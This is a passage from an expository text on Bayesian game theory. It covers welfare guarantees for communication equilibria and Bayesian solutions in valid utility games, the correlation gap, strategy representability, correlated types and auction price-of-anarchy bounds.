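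**Step 1: the incentive constraint.** Fix the true type θ_i and the invented profile θ′. In the general constraint, take the false report to be θ′_i, and let φ assign the same action, a_i^(θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ), to every piece of advice. Then

E_θ₋ᵢ E_a∼π(θ) [ v_i(a) ] ≥ E_θ₋ᵢ E_a∼π(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) [ v_i(a_i^(θᵢ, θ′₋ᵢ), a_−i) ].

This uses the combined constraint, since the player both lies and disobeys. The action is always available because it belongs to the player's true type.

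In **Step 2**, we take the expectation of both sides over θ_i and θ′, with θ′ drawn from the prior independently of θ. The left side becomes player i's expected payoff in equilibrium. On the right side, the player's lie is now random, and it isn't profitable because no particular lie is.

**Step 3: the exchange.** There are two type profiles on the right. The mediator hears (θ′_i, θ_−i), and the player optimises for (θ_i, θ′_−i). Each mixes real and invented types. Because the prior is independent, each mixture is nevertheless an ordinary draw from the prior, and the two draws are independent of each other. We can therefore swap θ_−i and θ′_−i:

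E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ v_i(a) ] ≥ E_θ E_θ′ E_a∼π(θ′) [ v_i(a_i^θ, a_−i) ].

Every player now faces the same lottery, π(θ′), and aims for the same optimal profile, a^θ. We can't take this step when types are correlated, because a mixture of real and invented types may rarely or never occur.

**Step 4: marginal contributions.** Add up the inequalities for all the players. By the marginal contribution condition, the right side is at least

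Σ_i E_θ E_θ′ E_a∼π(θ′) [ f(a_i^θ | a_−i) ].

**Step 5 (submodularity).** As with known types, we measure each contribution against the larger set {a_1, …, a_n} ∪ {a_1^θ, …, a_{i−1}^θ}, which cannot increase the contribution. This set contains actions from two type profiles, θ and θ′, so this step requires a single f that covers all types. For example, the set may contain both "drive, with a licence" and "sort, without a licence" for the same volunteer.

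**Step 6: telescoping and monotonicity.** The contributions add up to the gain from adding all of a^θ to a, and the combined set is worth at least W(a^θ). The sum is therefore at least

E_θ [ W(a^θ) ] − E_θ′ E_a∼π(θ′) [ W(a) ].

**Step 7: total utility.** The first of these terms is OPT. The second is the welfare of the equilibrium itself, because θ′ follows the prior. On the left side of the summed inequalities are the players' expected payoffs, which total at most the welfare of the equilibrium. So

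E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ W(a) ] ≥ OPT − E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ W(a) ],

and every communication equilibrium achieves at least half of OPT.

The random lie works because it hides the player's true type from the mediator without changing the mix of reports the mediator hears. To do this, the lie must match the prior probability of each type. Suppose volunteer 1 claims to hold a licence two times in three, whatever the truth. The mediator then hears each pair of reports as often as when both volunteers are honest, and volunteer 2 receives the usual mix of advice. If volunteer 1 claimed a licence half the time instead, the mix of reports would change, and the welfare subtracted in step 6 would not be the equilibrium welfare.

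The proof also works under much weaker conditions than those of a communication equilibrium. The deviating player never looks at the advice, so the bound still holds if players must decide whether to ignore the advice before they hear it. Step 2 averages over types, so it is enough that a player cannot gain on average by being dishonest, even if some types could.

Fujii's 2023 paper already used false reports in this way, but only for communication equilibria that are also strategy-representable, and it presents both properties as necessary to the proof. Strategy-representability seems unnecessary there too. Where the proof has players follow strategies drawn in advance, one can use a draw from π(θ′_i, θ_−i) instead, and the inequalities still follow from the incentive constraints.

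The older argument proves the bound of one half for agent-normal-form correlated equilibria, and a separate argument, based on the random lie, proves it for communication equilibria. Both arguments may not apply when the mediator verifies types.

### The argument in the East–West game

The East–West game is a Bayesian valid utility game, where f is the number of places that A and B visit. As before, A goes East with probability p after B reports "East" and with probability q after B reports "West". A always gets 1, so we only need to find how much B can get.

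Suppose B reports East or West with equal probability, whatever its true type. A then goes East with probability (p + q)/2, so B gets 1 − (p + q)/2 if its type is East and (p + q)/2 if its type is West. The average over the two types is 1/2 for every mediator.

| What the mediator does | Average payoff of an honest B | Average payoff of a B who reports at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sends A away from B | 1 | ½ |
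| Always sends A East | ½ | ½ |
| Sends A after B | 0 | ½ |

In equilibrium, B must do at least as well by being honest as by reporting at random, so B gets at least 1/2 on average and welfare is at least 1.5. This is the true minimum, because the mediator can reach it by always sending A East. An honest B gets (1 − p + q)/2 on average, which is at least 1/2 exactly when p ≤ q, the honesty condition found earlier. So in this game, considering only random lies gives the same honesty condition and minimum welfare as considering all lies.

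The general theorem guarantees only 1, half of the OPT of 2. The mediator who always sends A East shows where the proof loses the other 0.5. When both players deviate as the proof prescribes, A gets 1 and B gets 1/2 on average, for a total of 1.5. Step 4 then replaces payoffs with marginal contributions. Because A has priority, A gets the full value of a place even when B has already covered it. This happens half the time, so A's marginal contribution averages only 1/2 and the sum drops to 1. Step 5 lowers the sum to 1/2 by also counting the actions that the players would have abandoned. The proof must also cover games in which these losses don't occur, such as the sellers' game, where the bound is exact.

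### No better guarantee is possible

The sellers' game also shows that no proof can guarantee more than half for the whole class. A game with known types is a Bayesian game in which each player has only one type, and any Nash equilibrium of it is a communication equilibrium, so the example of the hill and the station applies here too. Each seller earns exactly what they add to welfare, so the same limit holds for basic utility games.

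The bound is also tight when types are uncertain, because always sending A East brings welfare close to half of OPT when B's type is almost certain to be East. No mediator can do worse than always sending A East. If East has probability x, with x at least 1/2, B can get at least 1 − x on average by drawing a report from the prior, so welfare is at least 2 − x. At x = 1 there is no private information, and the game becomes the kind of priority game that Fujii uses to illustrate Vetta's bound.

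Syrgkanis remarks that when a smoothness bound is tight for known types, the guarantee is the same with private types, so better-informed players need not do better. This remark concerns the worst game in a class. In the East–West game, A's ignorance protects B, and the worst equilibrium would be worse if everybody knew where B was going.

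## A mediator who already knows the types

The guarantee of half of OPT depends on players being able to lie to the mediator. Players can't lie in a Bayesian solution, and some Bayesian solutions achieve less than half of OPT even when types are independent. Fujii shows this with a larger version of the East–West game.

### Sending every rival to an occupied place

There are n places, each worth 1, and n players. Half the players have low priority, like B. Each of them can go to only one place, drawn uniformly and independently at random, and that place is the player's type. The other half have high priority, like A, and can go anywhere. High-priority players at the same place share its value equally. Low-priority players share it only if no high-priority player is there. Welfare is the number of places visited.

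A malicious mediator pairs each high-priority player with a different low-priority player at random, and tells the high-priority player to go where their partner goes. When n = 2, this is the mediator who sends A after B.

Suppose n = 4. One time in four, both low-priority players have the same place, so all four players end up there. Otherwise the four visit two places, so welfare averages 1.75. A better mediator would send the high-priority players to two empty places, for an average of 3.75.

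The low-priority players have no other action, so only the high-priority players could disobey. One who hears "go to place 3" can infer that a low-priority player is there, but this doesn't reduce their payoff. Their payoff depends on where the other high-priority player is, and that player is following somebody who is equally likely to be at any of the four places. The chance of having to share is therefore 1/4 at every place, and the expected payoff is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8 wherever the player goes. The player gains nothing by disobeying, so the plan is a Bayesian solution. The same argument works for any n, because the advice a high-priority player hears is independent of where the other high-priority players are going.

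As n grows, the chance that no low-priority player has a given place, (1 − 1/n)^(n/2), approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.607. The malicious mediator leaves these places empty, so welfare is about 0.393n. At the optimum, the high-priority players fill n/2 of them, which raises welfare to about 0.893n.

| n | Welfare with the malicious mediator | OPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 0.467 |
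| 10 | 4.10 | 9.10 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 39.5 | 89.5 | 0.441 |
| Very large | 0.393n | 0.893n | 0.440 |

The ratio is below one half when n is larger than 2 because the high-priority players interfere with each other as well as with the low-priority players. Those who had to share would move if they knew which places were empty, but the mediator tells them only about a place that is already occupied.

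No player does better under this plan than at the optimum. In a large game, a low-priority player gets nothing instead of about 0.787 on average, and a high-priority player gets 0.787 instead of 1.

### What a lie would change

Now suppose the mediator has to ask the low-priority players where they are going. With four players, a low-priority player who answers honestly always gets 0, because a high-priority player always goes to the same place. Naming a different place sends that rival elsewhere. The liar is then alone unless the other low-priority player is there too, along with the other high-priority player, which happens with probability 1/4. Lying therefore raises the expected payoff from 0 to 3/4, or to about 0.607 in a large game.

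Every communication equilibrium of this game achieves at least half of OPT, or about 0.447n. The malicious mediator's plan achieves only 0.393n, so it is not a communication equilibrium.

### Half of what the players could do on their own

A welfare guarantee still holds even when players can't lie, but against a weaker benchmark. Let s* be the strategy profile with the highest expected welfare, the best the players could do if they all wanted to maximise welfare but each knew only their own type. In a valid utility game, every Bayesian solution π achieves at least half the expected welfare of s*.

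To prove this, suppose each player i considers ignoring the advice and playing s*_i(θ_i). This action depends only on the player's own type, so the player doesn't have to guess anything about the others. Obedience implies that

E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ v_i(a) ] ≥ E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ v_i(s*_i(θ_i), a_−i) ].

Every player here faces the same lottery, π(θ), and aims for the same target, s*(θ). The smoothness inequality for known types therefore applies at each type profile, with s*(θ) as the target. Adding up over the players and using the total utility condition gives

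E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ W(a) ] ≥ E_θ [ W(s*(θ)) ] − E_θ E_a∼π(θ) [ W(a) ],

and so π achieves at least half of E_θ[W(s*(θ))].

Unlike the proof for communication equilibria, this one never replaces real types with invented ones, so it holds even when types are correlated. It also holds if players must decide whether to ignore the advice before they hear it.

In the game with n places, the best strategy profile has the high-priority players agree in advance to go to n/2 different places. Each remaining place then has a 0.393 probability of being visited by at least one low-priority player, which brings the total to about 0.697n. The malicious mediator achieves 0.393n, or 56% of this, slightly more than the guaranteed half.

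### The strategy representability gap

It remains to compare s* with OPT. Their ratio is the strategy representability gap:

max_s E_θ [ W(s(θ)) ] / E_θ [ max_a W(a) ].

The only difference between the numerator and the denominator is that somebody picks an action for every type of every player before chance draws the types in the numerator, and after the draw in the denominator. Individual payoffs don't appear in the formula, so the ratio is the same however the players divide the welfare. It is 15/17 for the volunteers, 3/4 for the original East–West game and about 0.78 for the game with n places.

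In *Bayesian Ignorance* (2010), Alon, Emek and colleagues had already studied the corresponding ratio for costs. In their games, k agents each need a route through a network, and everyone who uses a link pays an equal share of its cost. If links run in only one direction, ignorance can multiply the lowest possible total cost by a factor proportional to k. In one example, all the agents could share one link that costs 1, but an agent who knows only their own destination can't tell which link that is, so most agents buy different ones.

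Ignorance always hurts agents who want to minimise the total cost, but it can help selfish ones. Alon and colleagues construct a network where the cost of the worst equilibrium among ignorant agents stays bounded as k grows, while the cost of the best equilibrium among informed agents grows like log k.

For valid utility games with independent types, Fujii proves that the gap is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The proof relies on a fact about random sets.

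### What independent choices can lose

Let X be a random set of actions, which may be correlated in any way, and let x_u be the probability that X contains the action u. Now build another random set X̂ by including each u with the same probability x_u, but independently of all the others. If f is non-negative, monotone and submodular, then

E f(X̂) ≥ (1 − 1/e) E f(X).

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, called the ratio of the two expectations the "correlation gap". They wanted to know how risky it is for a planner to assume that demands are independent when the planner knows only the probability of each one. According to *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016), they had rediscovered an inequality from a 2007 paper by Calinescu, Chekuri, Pál and Vondrák.

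An example from Agrawal and colleagues shows where the constant comes from. There are n items, and a set is worth 1 if it contains at least one of them. If X contains exactly one item, each with probability 1/n, it is always worth 1. The independent version includes each item separately with probability 1/n, so it sometimes contains several items, which are worth no more than one. It is empty with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e as n grows, so its expected value approaches 1 − 1/e.

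Chekuri and Livanos (2021) mention in *On Submodular Prophet Inequalities and Correlation Gap* that the usual proofs of the inequality treat the set as growing over time. One version goes as follows.

1. Over the course of an hour, let each action u arrive at random moments, at a rate of x_u per hour and independently of the others. Let S(t) be the set of actions that have arrived by time t.
2. By the end of the hour, u has arrived with probability 1 − e^(−x_u), which is at most x_u. Since f is monotone, the final set is worth no more than X̂ on average.
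3. At time t, the value of the set is growing at an expected rate of Σ_u x_u f(u | S(t)). By submodularity, this is at least the expected gain from adding a fresh draw of X all at once.
4. By monotonicity, that gain is at least E f(X) − f(S(t)), the amount by which the current set falls short of E f(X).

The expected shortfall therefore shrinks at a rate at least equal to its current size. It starts at no more than E f(X), so after an hour it is at most E f(X)/e.

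The inequality requires f to be monotone. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* gives a counterexample with two elements, which we can picture as a concert and roadworks next to the stage. The concert is worth 1 if there are no roadworks and nothing otherwise. If the town holds the concert on one day in ten and does roadworks on the other nine, the average value is 0.1 a day. If it schedules the two independently at the same frequencies, the average is 0.01. The ratio of the second average to the first approaches 0 as concerts become rarer.

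Requiring a weaker form of independence does not help in the worst case either. Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, considers the best random set in which any two elements are independent but larger groups need not be. Such a set always achieves at least 3/4 of E f(X) with up to four elements, but the guarantee falls back to 1 − 1/e as the number of elements grows.

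### From random sets to strategies

To apply the inequality to a game, let X be the set of actions in the optimal profile a^θ, so that E f(X) = OPT. Suppose every player imitates this profile by inventing types for the other players, as a single deviating player did in the proof for Bayes–Nash equilibria.

Because the prior is independent, each player takes each action as often as at the optimum, and the players' choices are independent. The result resembles X̂, except that each player takes exactly one action, whereas X̂ may contain several actions for one player and none for another.

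Taking exactly one action is at least as good on average as including each of a player's actions independently with the same probabilities. If the other players' actions form a fixed set Y, a player who takes one action, choosing u with probability x_u, adds Σ_u x_u f(u | Y) on average. Including each action independently adds at most this much on average, because submodularity means that actions taken together add at most the sum of their separate contributions. Applying this comparison to one player after another shows that the imitators achieve at least E f(X̂), and so at least (1 − 1/e) OPT.

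The imitators' strategies are random, but some fixed strategy profile must do at least as well as their average, so the strategy representability gap is at least 1 − 1/e.

With correlated types the proof breaks down, because the players' choices are no longer independent, and the gap can be much worse.

### A matching that nobody can find alone

Fujii uses a random matching problem to show that the bound of 1 − 1/e can't be improved. There are n players and n places, and welfare is again the number of places visited. Each player has a private list of places they can go. Each place is on each player's list independently with probability 2 ln n / n, so with 1,000 players a list contains about 14 places.

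Someone who saw all the lists could almost certainly give every player a different place, so OPT is close to n. The main obstacle would be a place on nobody's list or a player with an empty list. With 1,000 players, the chance that some place is on nobody's list is about one in a thousand. If the lists were half as long, there would typically be about one such place.

The players can't find this matching themselves, because no agreement made in advance can ensure that a particular player will be able to take a particular place. With 1,000 players, place 1 is on player 1's list less than 2% of the time. If everyone could go everywhere, they could agree that player 1 takes place 1, player 2 takes place 2 and so on.

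To turn this into a bound, let x_i(u) be the probability that player i goes to place u under some strategy profile. This is at most 2 ln n / n, since u has to be on the player's list. The lists are independent, so nobody goes to u with probability

∏_i (1 − x_i(u)) ≈ exp(−Σ_i x_i(u)).

The approximation is good because each x_i(u) is small. These probabilities sum to n over all players and places, so the expected number of visitors to a place, Σ_i x_i(u), averages 1. Because the exponential is convex, spreading the visitors unevenly can only leave more places empty. About n/e places therefore stay empty even under the best strategies, and welfare is at most about (1 − 1/e)n. For 1,000 players, the exact calculation gives at most 637 occupied places.

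Players come close to this limit if each picks a place at random from their own list. Nearly all the loss comes from missing information, since a planner who saw the lists would lose almost nothing.

### Between 0.316 and 0.44

For valid utility games with independent types, a Bayesian solution achieves at least half the welfare of the best strategy profile, which achieves at least 1 − 1/e of OPT. The price of anarchy for Bayesian solutions is therefore at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 0.316, and the game with n places shows that it is at most about 0.44.

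A game could reach 0.316 only if both losses were as large as possible at the same time. The games considered so far don't come close to that:

| Game and equilibrium | Equilibrium ÷ best strategy profile | Best strategy profile ÷ OPT | Equilibrium ÷ OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream sellers on the hill and at the station | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| East–West, with A sent after B | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
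| n places, with every rival sent to an occupied one | 0.565 | 0.780 | 0.440 |
| Lower bound from the proof | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.316 |

The sellers have no private information, so the best strategy profile is the optimum. In the other two games, the mediator exploits the high-priority players' ignorance, but this ignorance also makes the best strategy profile worse, which brings it closer to the equilibrium.

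Changing the number of players lowers the upper limit a little. With about 0.567n players in each group, there are just enough high-priority players to fill every place that the low-priority players leave empty, so OPT is close to n. The high-priority players are still indifferent between all places, and the malicious mediator still covers only the low-priority players' places, about 0.433n of them, so the ratio is about 0.433.

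Fujii still gave the interval as 0.316 to 0.441 in a talk in October 2025, and no later paper appears to have narrowed it. A proof that raises the lower end would probably have to compare the equilibrium with OPT directly, as the proof for communication equilibria does, instead of going through the best strategy profile. The difference between the two methods is largest in games like the matching problem. Every communication equilibrium there fills at least about n/2 places, which is 79% of what the best strategies can fill, regardless of how the players divide the value of a place, as long as the game is valid. For a mediator who already knows the lists, the argument that goes through the best strategy profile guarantees only 0.316n.

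## Players whose types are correlated

The guarantees of half of OPT for communication equilibria and 0.316 of OPT for Bayesian solutions both assume independent types. But players' circumstances often have a common cause, such as Fujii's examples of weather and traffic, which delay many commuters at once. When types can be correlated in any way, the guarantee in valid utility games shrinks like 1/√n as the number of players n grows, so no fixed fraction of OPT is guaranteed for every n. This holds whether the mediator relies on reports, verifies types, or there is no mediator.

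### One roomy market

Fujii proves this with an example about lists of numbers, which we can picture as trading permits. There are 100 traders and ten markets, and each market has 100 numbered stalls. Each trader's permit lists one stall in each market, and the trader must choose one of these ten stalls. In each of nine markets, every permit lists the same stall. In the other, the roomy market, every permit lists a different stall. Nobody knows which market is roomy. An occupied stall is worth 1, split equally among the traders there, so welfare is the number of occupied stalls.

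In general there are n players and k markets, and a type is a vector ℓ = (ℓ_1, …, ℓ_k) of numbers from 1 to n. The roomy market j is drawn at random. For each other market, one number is drawn at random and given to every player as the entry for that market. The numbers 1 to n are then randomly assigned to the players, one each, as their j-th entries. A player with type ℓ who chooses action h takes stall ℓ_h in market h.

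If everyone goes to market j, they occupy n stalls. Since n players can't occupy more than that, OPT = n.

Now suppose the traders have only their own permits to go by. Whichever market is roomy, every possible permit is equally likely, so a trader's own permit says nothing about j. Any strategy therefore takes a trader to the roomy market with probability 1/k, and on average n/k traders go there and occupy a stall each. In any other market, all the traders who turn up are at the same stall, so the other markets add at most k − 1 stalls between them. The expected welfare of any strategy profile is at most

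n/k + k − 1,

which Fujii rounds up to n/k + k. The traders can reach this limit by agreeing in advance that n/k of them will go to each market. With 100 traders, the number of markets matters as follows.

| Markets (k) | Stalls occupied in the roomy market | Stalls occupied elsewhere | Welfare of the best strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
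| 20 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| 50 | 2 | 49 | 51 |

Many traders find the roomy market by luck if there are few markets, and they occupy a lot of stalls just by spreading out if there are many. The worst case is k = √n, where welfare is 2√n − 1 and the strategy representability gap is less than 2/√n. The gap is 0.19 for 100 traders and 10 markets, and about 0.02 for 10,000 traders and 100 markets. With independent types, the gap could never fall below 0.63.

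Any two traders could find the roomy market by comparing permits, because their permits differ in exactly one entry.

The ratio can be even smaller in games where no single function f gives the welfare for every type profile. In another of Fujii's examples, two numbers a and b are drawn at random from 0 to n − 1, and player i's type is ai + b modulo n. Each player gets 1 for naming a. Players 1 and 2 could work out a by subtracting player 1's type from player 2's, modulo n, but a single type reveals nothing about a, so on average only one player is right and the ratio is 1/n. The traders do better because a stall has the same value whatever is on the other permits, so spreading out always has some value.

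### What the worst equilibrium inherits

Fujii notes that in any game, the strategy representability gap limits the share of OPT that the worst Bayes–Nash equilibrium can achieve. In such an equilibrium, each player acts on their own type, perhaps with some randomness, so expected welfare is an average over strategy profiles and can't exceed the welfare of the best profile.

Since every Bayes–Nash equilibrium gives a communication equilibrium with the same outcome, the limit also applies to the worst communication equilibrium.

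In the market game, sending ten traders to each market is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. A trader who goes to the assigned market has a one in ten chance of getting a stall alone and otherwise shares one with nine others, for an expected payoff of 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/10 = 0.19. A trader who switched markets would share with ten others unless the new market was the roomy one, for an expected payoff of only 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/11 ≈ 0.18. No trader gains by switching, so 19 stalls are occupied out of a possible 100. If a mediator ignores all reports and always recommends these assignments, the result is a communication equilibrium with welfare far below half of OPT.

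In the same game, a better mediator asks traders for their permits, compares them and sends everyone to the roomy market. Each trader then gets 1, the most anyone can get, so nobody has a reason to lie or disobey. Welfare is 100, which is optimal, while the worst communication equilibrium has welfare of at most 19.

### The exchange that fails

The proof of the one-half guarantee uses a deviation in which each player sends the mediator a random false report, invents types for the others, and plays their own part of the optimum for those invented types. With correlated types, the incentive constraint still rules out any gain from this deviation, but the next step, which swaps the other players' real types θ_−i with the invented types θ′_−i, fails.

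With a correlated prior, the other players' real types follow the distribution ρ(θ_−i | θ_i), which depends on the player's own type. If the player draws the invented types from the prior without conditioning on θ_i, their distribution differs from that of the real types, so exchanging the two changes the expectation. The player might also be optimising for a type profile that can't occur.

The player could instead invent types that fit θ_i. Real and invented types then have the same distribution given θ_i, so the exchange is valid for one player at a time, at least when the mediator ignores reports. But the proof adds up the inequalities for all the players, which requires them all to face the same actions, and in the market game they don't. After the exchange, a trader goes to the market that is actually roomy, while the others act on permits invented to fit that trader's own. Nine times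 in ten, these invented permits all list the trader's own stall in that market, so everyone assigned to the market crowds onto that stall. This happens to each of the 100 traders, each at a different stall. The telescoping sum requires a single type profile, and no single profile could put the crowd at all 100 stalls.

In the equilibrium with ten traders in each market, each trader could deviate by inventing permits for the others and going to whichever market would then be roomy. This amounts to choosing a market at random. The traders' expected payoffs from deviating alone in this way add up to about 18. For the proof to work, the sum would have to be at least OPT minus the equilibrium welfare, which is 81.

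Correlation also usually lets the mediator detect a random false report, which would look like any other report if types were independent. A random permit almost never fits the other 99, and when it doesn't fit, the mediator knows that somebody has lied. The mediator can then give advice that honest players would never hear. This advice has no effect on expected welfare in equilibrium, because the reported type profile never occurs.

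### How bad it can get

Fujii also proves that the gap is never much smaller than in the market game. Let S be the expected welfare of the best strategy profile. In any valid utility game, when √n is a whole number,

S ≥ OPT / (3.58 √n),

where 3.58 stands for 2 + 1/(1 − 1/e). (For other values of n the constant is slightly worse.)

For each type of a player, the proof divides actions into frequent ones, which the optimum assigns to that type with probability at least 1/√n, and rare ones. It treats the two groups differently and bounds OPT by three amounts.

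1. **Frequent actions.** A type has at most √n of them, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. Let every type list its frequent actions in some order. "Take the first action on your list" is a strategy profile, and so is "take the second", and so on. These √n profiles include every frequent action between them. By submodularity, all the frequent actions together are worth at most the sum of what the profiles achieve, which is at most √n × S.
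2. **Rare actions.** Give each player a random bundle that contains each of their rare actions independently, with √n times the probability it has at the optimum. If we thin out these bundles by a factor of √n, diminishing returns imply that at least 1/√n of their value remains. Players who each choose one action at random can match what remains, so the full bundles are also worth at most √n × S.
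3. **What the optimum adds to these.** A frequent action adds nothing, since the first group already contains it. A rare action is in the player's bundle √n times as often as the player takes it at the optimum, so on average a player's optimal action adds at most 1/√n of the value of their own bundle. The average bundle is worth at most S/(1 − 1/e), or 1.58 S. Over n players this comes to at most 1.58 √n × S.

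The bound on the average bundle uses the correlation gap. Fujii divides the players into √n groups of equal size and supposes that one randomly chosen group uses its full bundles while everyone else does nothing. Each action then occurs no more often than at the optimum, so players who choose independently with the optimum's frequencies achieve at least 1 − 1/e of that arrangement's value. The chosen group's bundles together are worth at least as much as the average bundle in the group.

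In the market game with k = 10, every action is frequent because each market is the right one with probability 1/10. The ten profiles in the first step are "everyone goes to market 1", "everyone goes to market 2" and so on. Each profile fills 100 stalls with probability 1/10 and one stall otherwise, for an average of 10.9. Better strategies exist, but these achieve a tenth of OPT.

For 100 players, the theorem guarantees that the best strategies achieve at least 2.8% of OPT, and in the market game they achieve 19%. The rate 1/√n is therefore correct, but its constant could be anywhere between about 0.28 and 2.

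Every Bayesian solution achieves at least half of S, and the proof does not require independent types. Combined with the guarantee for strategies, this implies that the price of anarchy for Bayesian solutions is at least 1/(7.2 √n). The same bound holds for every smaller class. The market game gives an upper bound of less than 2/√n for all of these classes, so their prices of anarchy are all of order 1/√n. A mediator who verified types could reduce welfare more than one who relied on reports when types are independent, but any such difference can only affect the constant factor when types are correlated.

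These are worst cases, and correlation can also be harmless. If each player's type reveals everyone else's, for instance because all the types depend on the same weather forecast, the players can carry out the optimum without help. The gap is then 1, and even Bayesian solutions achieve at least half of OPT.

### Deviations that require no guessing

The efficiency guarantee that smoothness gives for independent types can fail when types are correlated. Roughgarden shows this with a routing game that has the same flaw as the market game. There are 100 drivers and 110 roads, and each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on the same road. Ten roads are open to everyone, and each driver also has one private road. A driver sees a list of eleven usable roads but can't tell which is private. If all drivers take their private roads, the total delay is 100. In equilibrium each picks a road from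 the list at random, so the ten common roads get crowded and the expected total delay is about 918. That is more than nine times the optimum, whereas smoothness guarantees a ratio of at most 2.5 for independent types. With n drivers the ratio grows like √n.

The guarantee does survive if players can find their part of the optimum without knowing the others' types. Roughgarden calls a rule for choosing optimal actions "separable" if each player's action under it depends only on that player's own type. Suppose that c_i(θ_i) is such a rule and that

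Σ_i v_i(θ; c_i(θ_i), a_−i) ≥ λ W(θ; c(θ)) − μ W(θ; a)

for every type profile θ and every action profile a available at θ. If welfare is also at least the sum of the payoffs, every Bayes–Nash equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of OPT, however the types are correlated. Each player considers playing c_i(θ_i), and since nobody invents any types, the proof has nothing to exchange. It also needs the inequality only within one type profile at a time, whereas the proof for independent types compares two.

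A separable optimal rule is a strategy profile that always achieves OPT, so the condition can hold only in games where the gap is 1. No such rule exists for the traders or the drivers.

It does exist in the generalised second-price auction, which search engines have used to sell advertising slots. Advertisers bid an amount per click, higher bidders get better slots, and each pays the next-highest bid. If they all bid half of what a click is worth to them, they end up in the right order, and nobody needs to know anyone else's value. Given any other bids, suppose one advertiser switches to bidding half their value. Either they get a slot at least as good as their optimal one and keep at least half of what that optimal slot is worth to them, or the bidder who holds that slot is already bidding at least half the advertiser's value. Summing over all advertisers gives the inequality with λ = 1/2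 and μ = 1, as long as nobody bids more than their value. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least a quarter of OPT.

*Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) replaces one half with a random fraction, which raises λ to 1 − 1/e and the guarantee to about 0.316. Roughgarden reports a further improvement to 0.342. These arguments still hold when a mediator knows every advertiser's value, because the deviation ignores the mediator's advice and doesn't depend on how the others chose their bids.

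For auctions, the deviation doesn't have to be part of an optimal profile, as long as the inequality compares its payoffs with the optimum. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* calls this "smoothness with private deviations", and other papers call it "semi-smoothness". The discriminatory auction, which sells identical units to the highest bidders and charges them their own bids, has this property. *Making Auctions Robust to Aftermarkets* (2021) shows that the auction's welfare guarantee holds for any joint distribution of values, even if the bidders can trade afterwards.

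Selling different goods in separate, simultaneous second-price auctions lacks this protection. In the usual proof, each bidder considers bidding only on the goods they would receive in the optimal allocation, which depends on what the others want. With independent valuations that have diminishing returns, equilibria achieve at least half of OPT. But Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011), in *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, point out that when valuations are correlated, the guaranteed share of OPT falls towards zero as the number of goods grows.

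## The welfare cost of keeping reports truthful in the best equilibrium

The truthful-reporting constraint protects B from a malicious mediator in the East–West game, but it can also lower welfare in the best equilibrium by preventing a benevolent mediator from using what players know. In an example of Fujii's with independent types, the loss is about a fifth of OPT.

### Games where players earn what they add

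In some valid utility games, even the best equilibrium has low welfare for reasons unrelated to information. Suppose everybody knows that East is worth 1.1, West is worth 1, A can go to either, and B can only go East. A has priority, so A goes East whatever anyone advises. Welfare is then 1.1, whereas sending A West and B East would give 2.1. A smaller premium on East brings the ratio arbitrarily close to one half. The best equilibrium can therefore be barely better than Vetta's lower bound for the worst equilibrium, which is half of OPT.

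To exclude such cases, Fujii turns to basic utility games, where each player's payoff is exactly what their action adds to welfare:

v_i(a) = W(a) − f(a_−i).

Here f(a_−i) is the welfare the other players' actions would produce without player i. In a basic game, A would get nothing for going to a place B already covers. The ice-cream sellers already play a basic game.

Vetta proved that when types are known, the optimum of a basic game is an equilibrium. If player i switches to another action, f(a_−i) stays the same, so the player's payoff changes by the same amount as welfare. No switch can raise welfare at the optimum, so none can raise the payoff of the player who makes it. This is why the sellers' optimum, with one at the harbour and the other in the park, is an equilibrium.

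### Verified types and no reports

A mediator who can verify types can recommend an optimal action profile for each type profile. In a basic game, players would follow this advice even if they knew everyone's type, so they also follow it when they don't know the others' types. The price of stability for Bayesian solutions is therefore 1, even when types are correlated.

Without reports, the players can do no better than s*, the strategy profile with the highest expected welfare. In a basic utility game, s* is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, because if some type of a player could gain by switching, expected welfare would rise by that gain times the type's probability, and s* would not be the best profile. The price of stability for Bayes–Nash equilibria therefore equals the strategy representability gap in every such game. Fujii's bounds on the gap then imply that the price of stability for the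 class is 1 − 1/e with independent types and of order 1/√n with correlated ones. The same bounds hold for strategic-form and agent-normal-form correlated equilibria, because no lottery over strategies does better than s*.

A similar argument works for some games in which players' incentives match total welfare only approximately. *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* (Syrgkanis, 2015) applies it to players who build a network and split the cost of each link equally among its users. If m players use a link that costs c, a player who joins them pays c/(m + 1). The argument uses a "potential" that counts the link as c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). Any switch by one player changes the potential by exactly as much as that player's cost, so the strategy profile with the lowest expected potential is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

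The potential is at least the total cost and, with n players, at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times that cost, which is about 5.2 times for 100 players. The equilibrium therefore costs at most that many times as much as the best strategy profile. Alon and colleagues had found that ignorance can make the best strategy profile cost far more than OPT when links run in only one direction. Syrgkanis proves that ignorance raises costs by at most a constant factor in several other cases, such as when players with independently drawn starting points all want to reach the same destination. A network designer could then publish a default route for every starting point, and players would have no reason to leave it.

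### A report that the mediator cannot use

Communication equilibria lie between these two cases, since the mediator can ask about types but cannot check the answers. Fujii's example has two players and three resources. We can picture the players as ice-cream sellers in another town, and the resources as a square worth 2, a beach worth 1 and a back lane worth a small amount ε.

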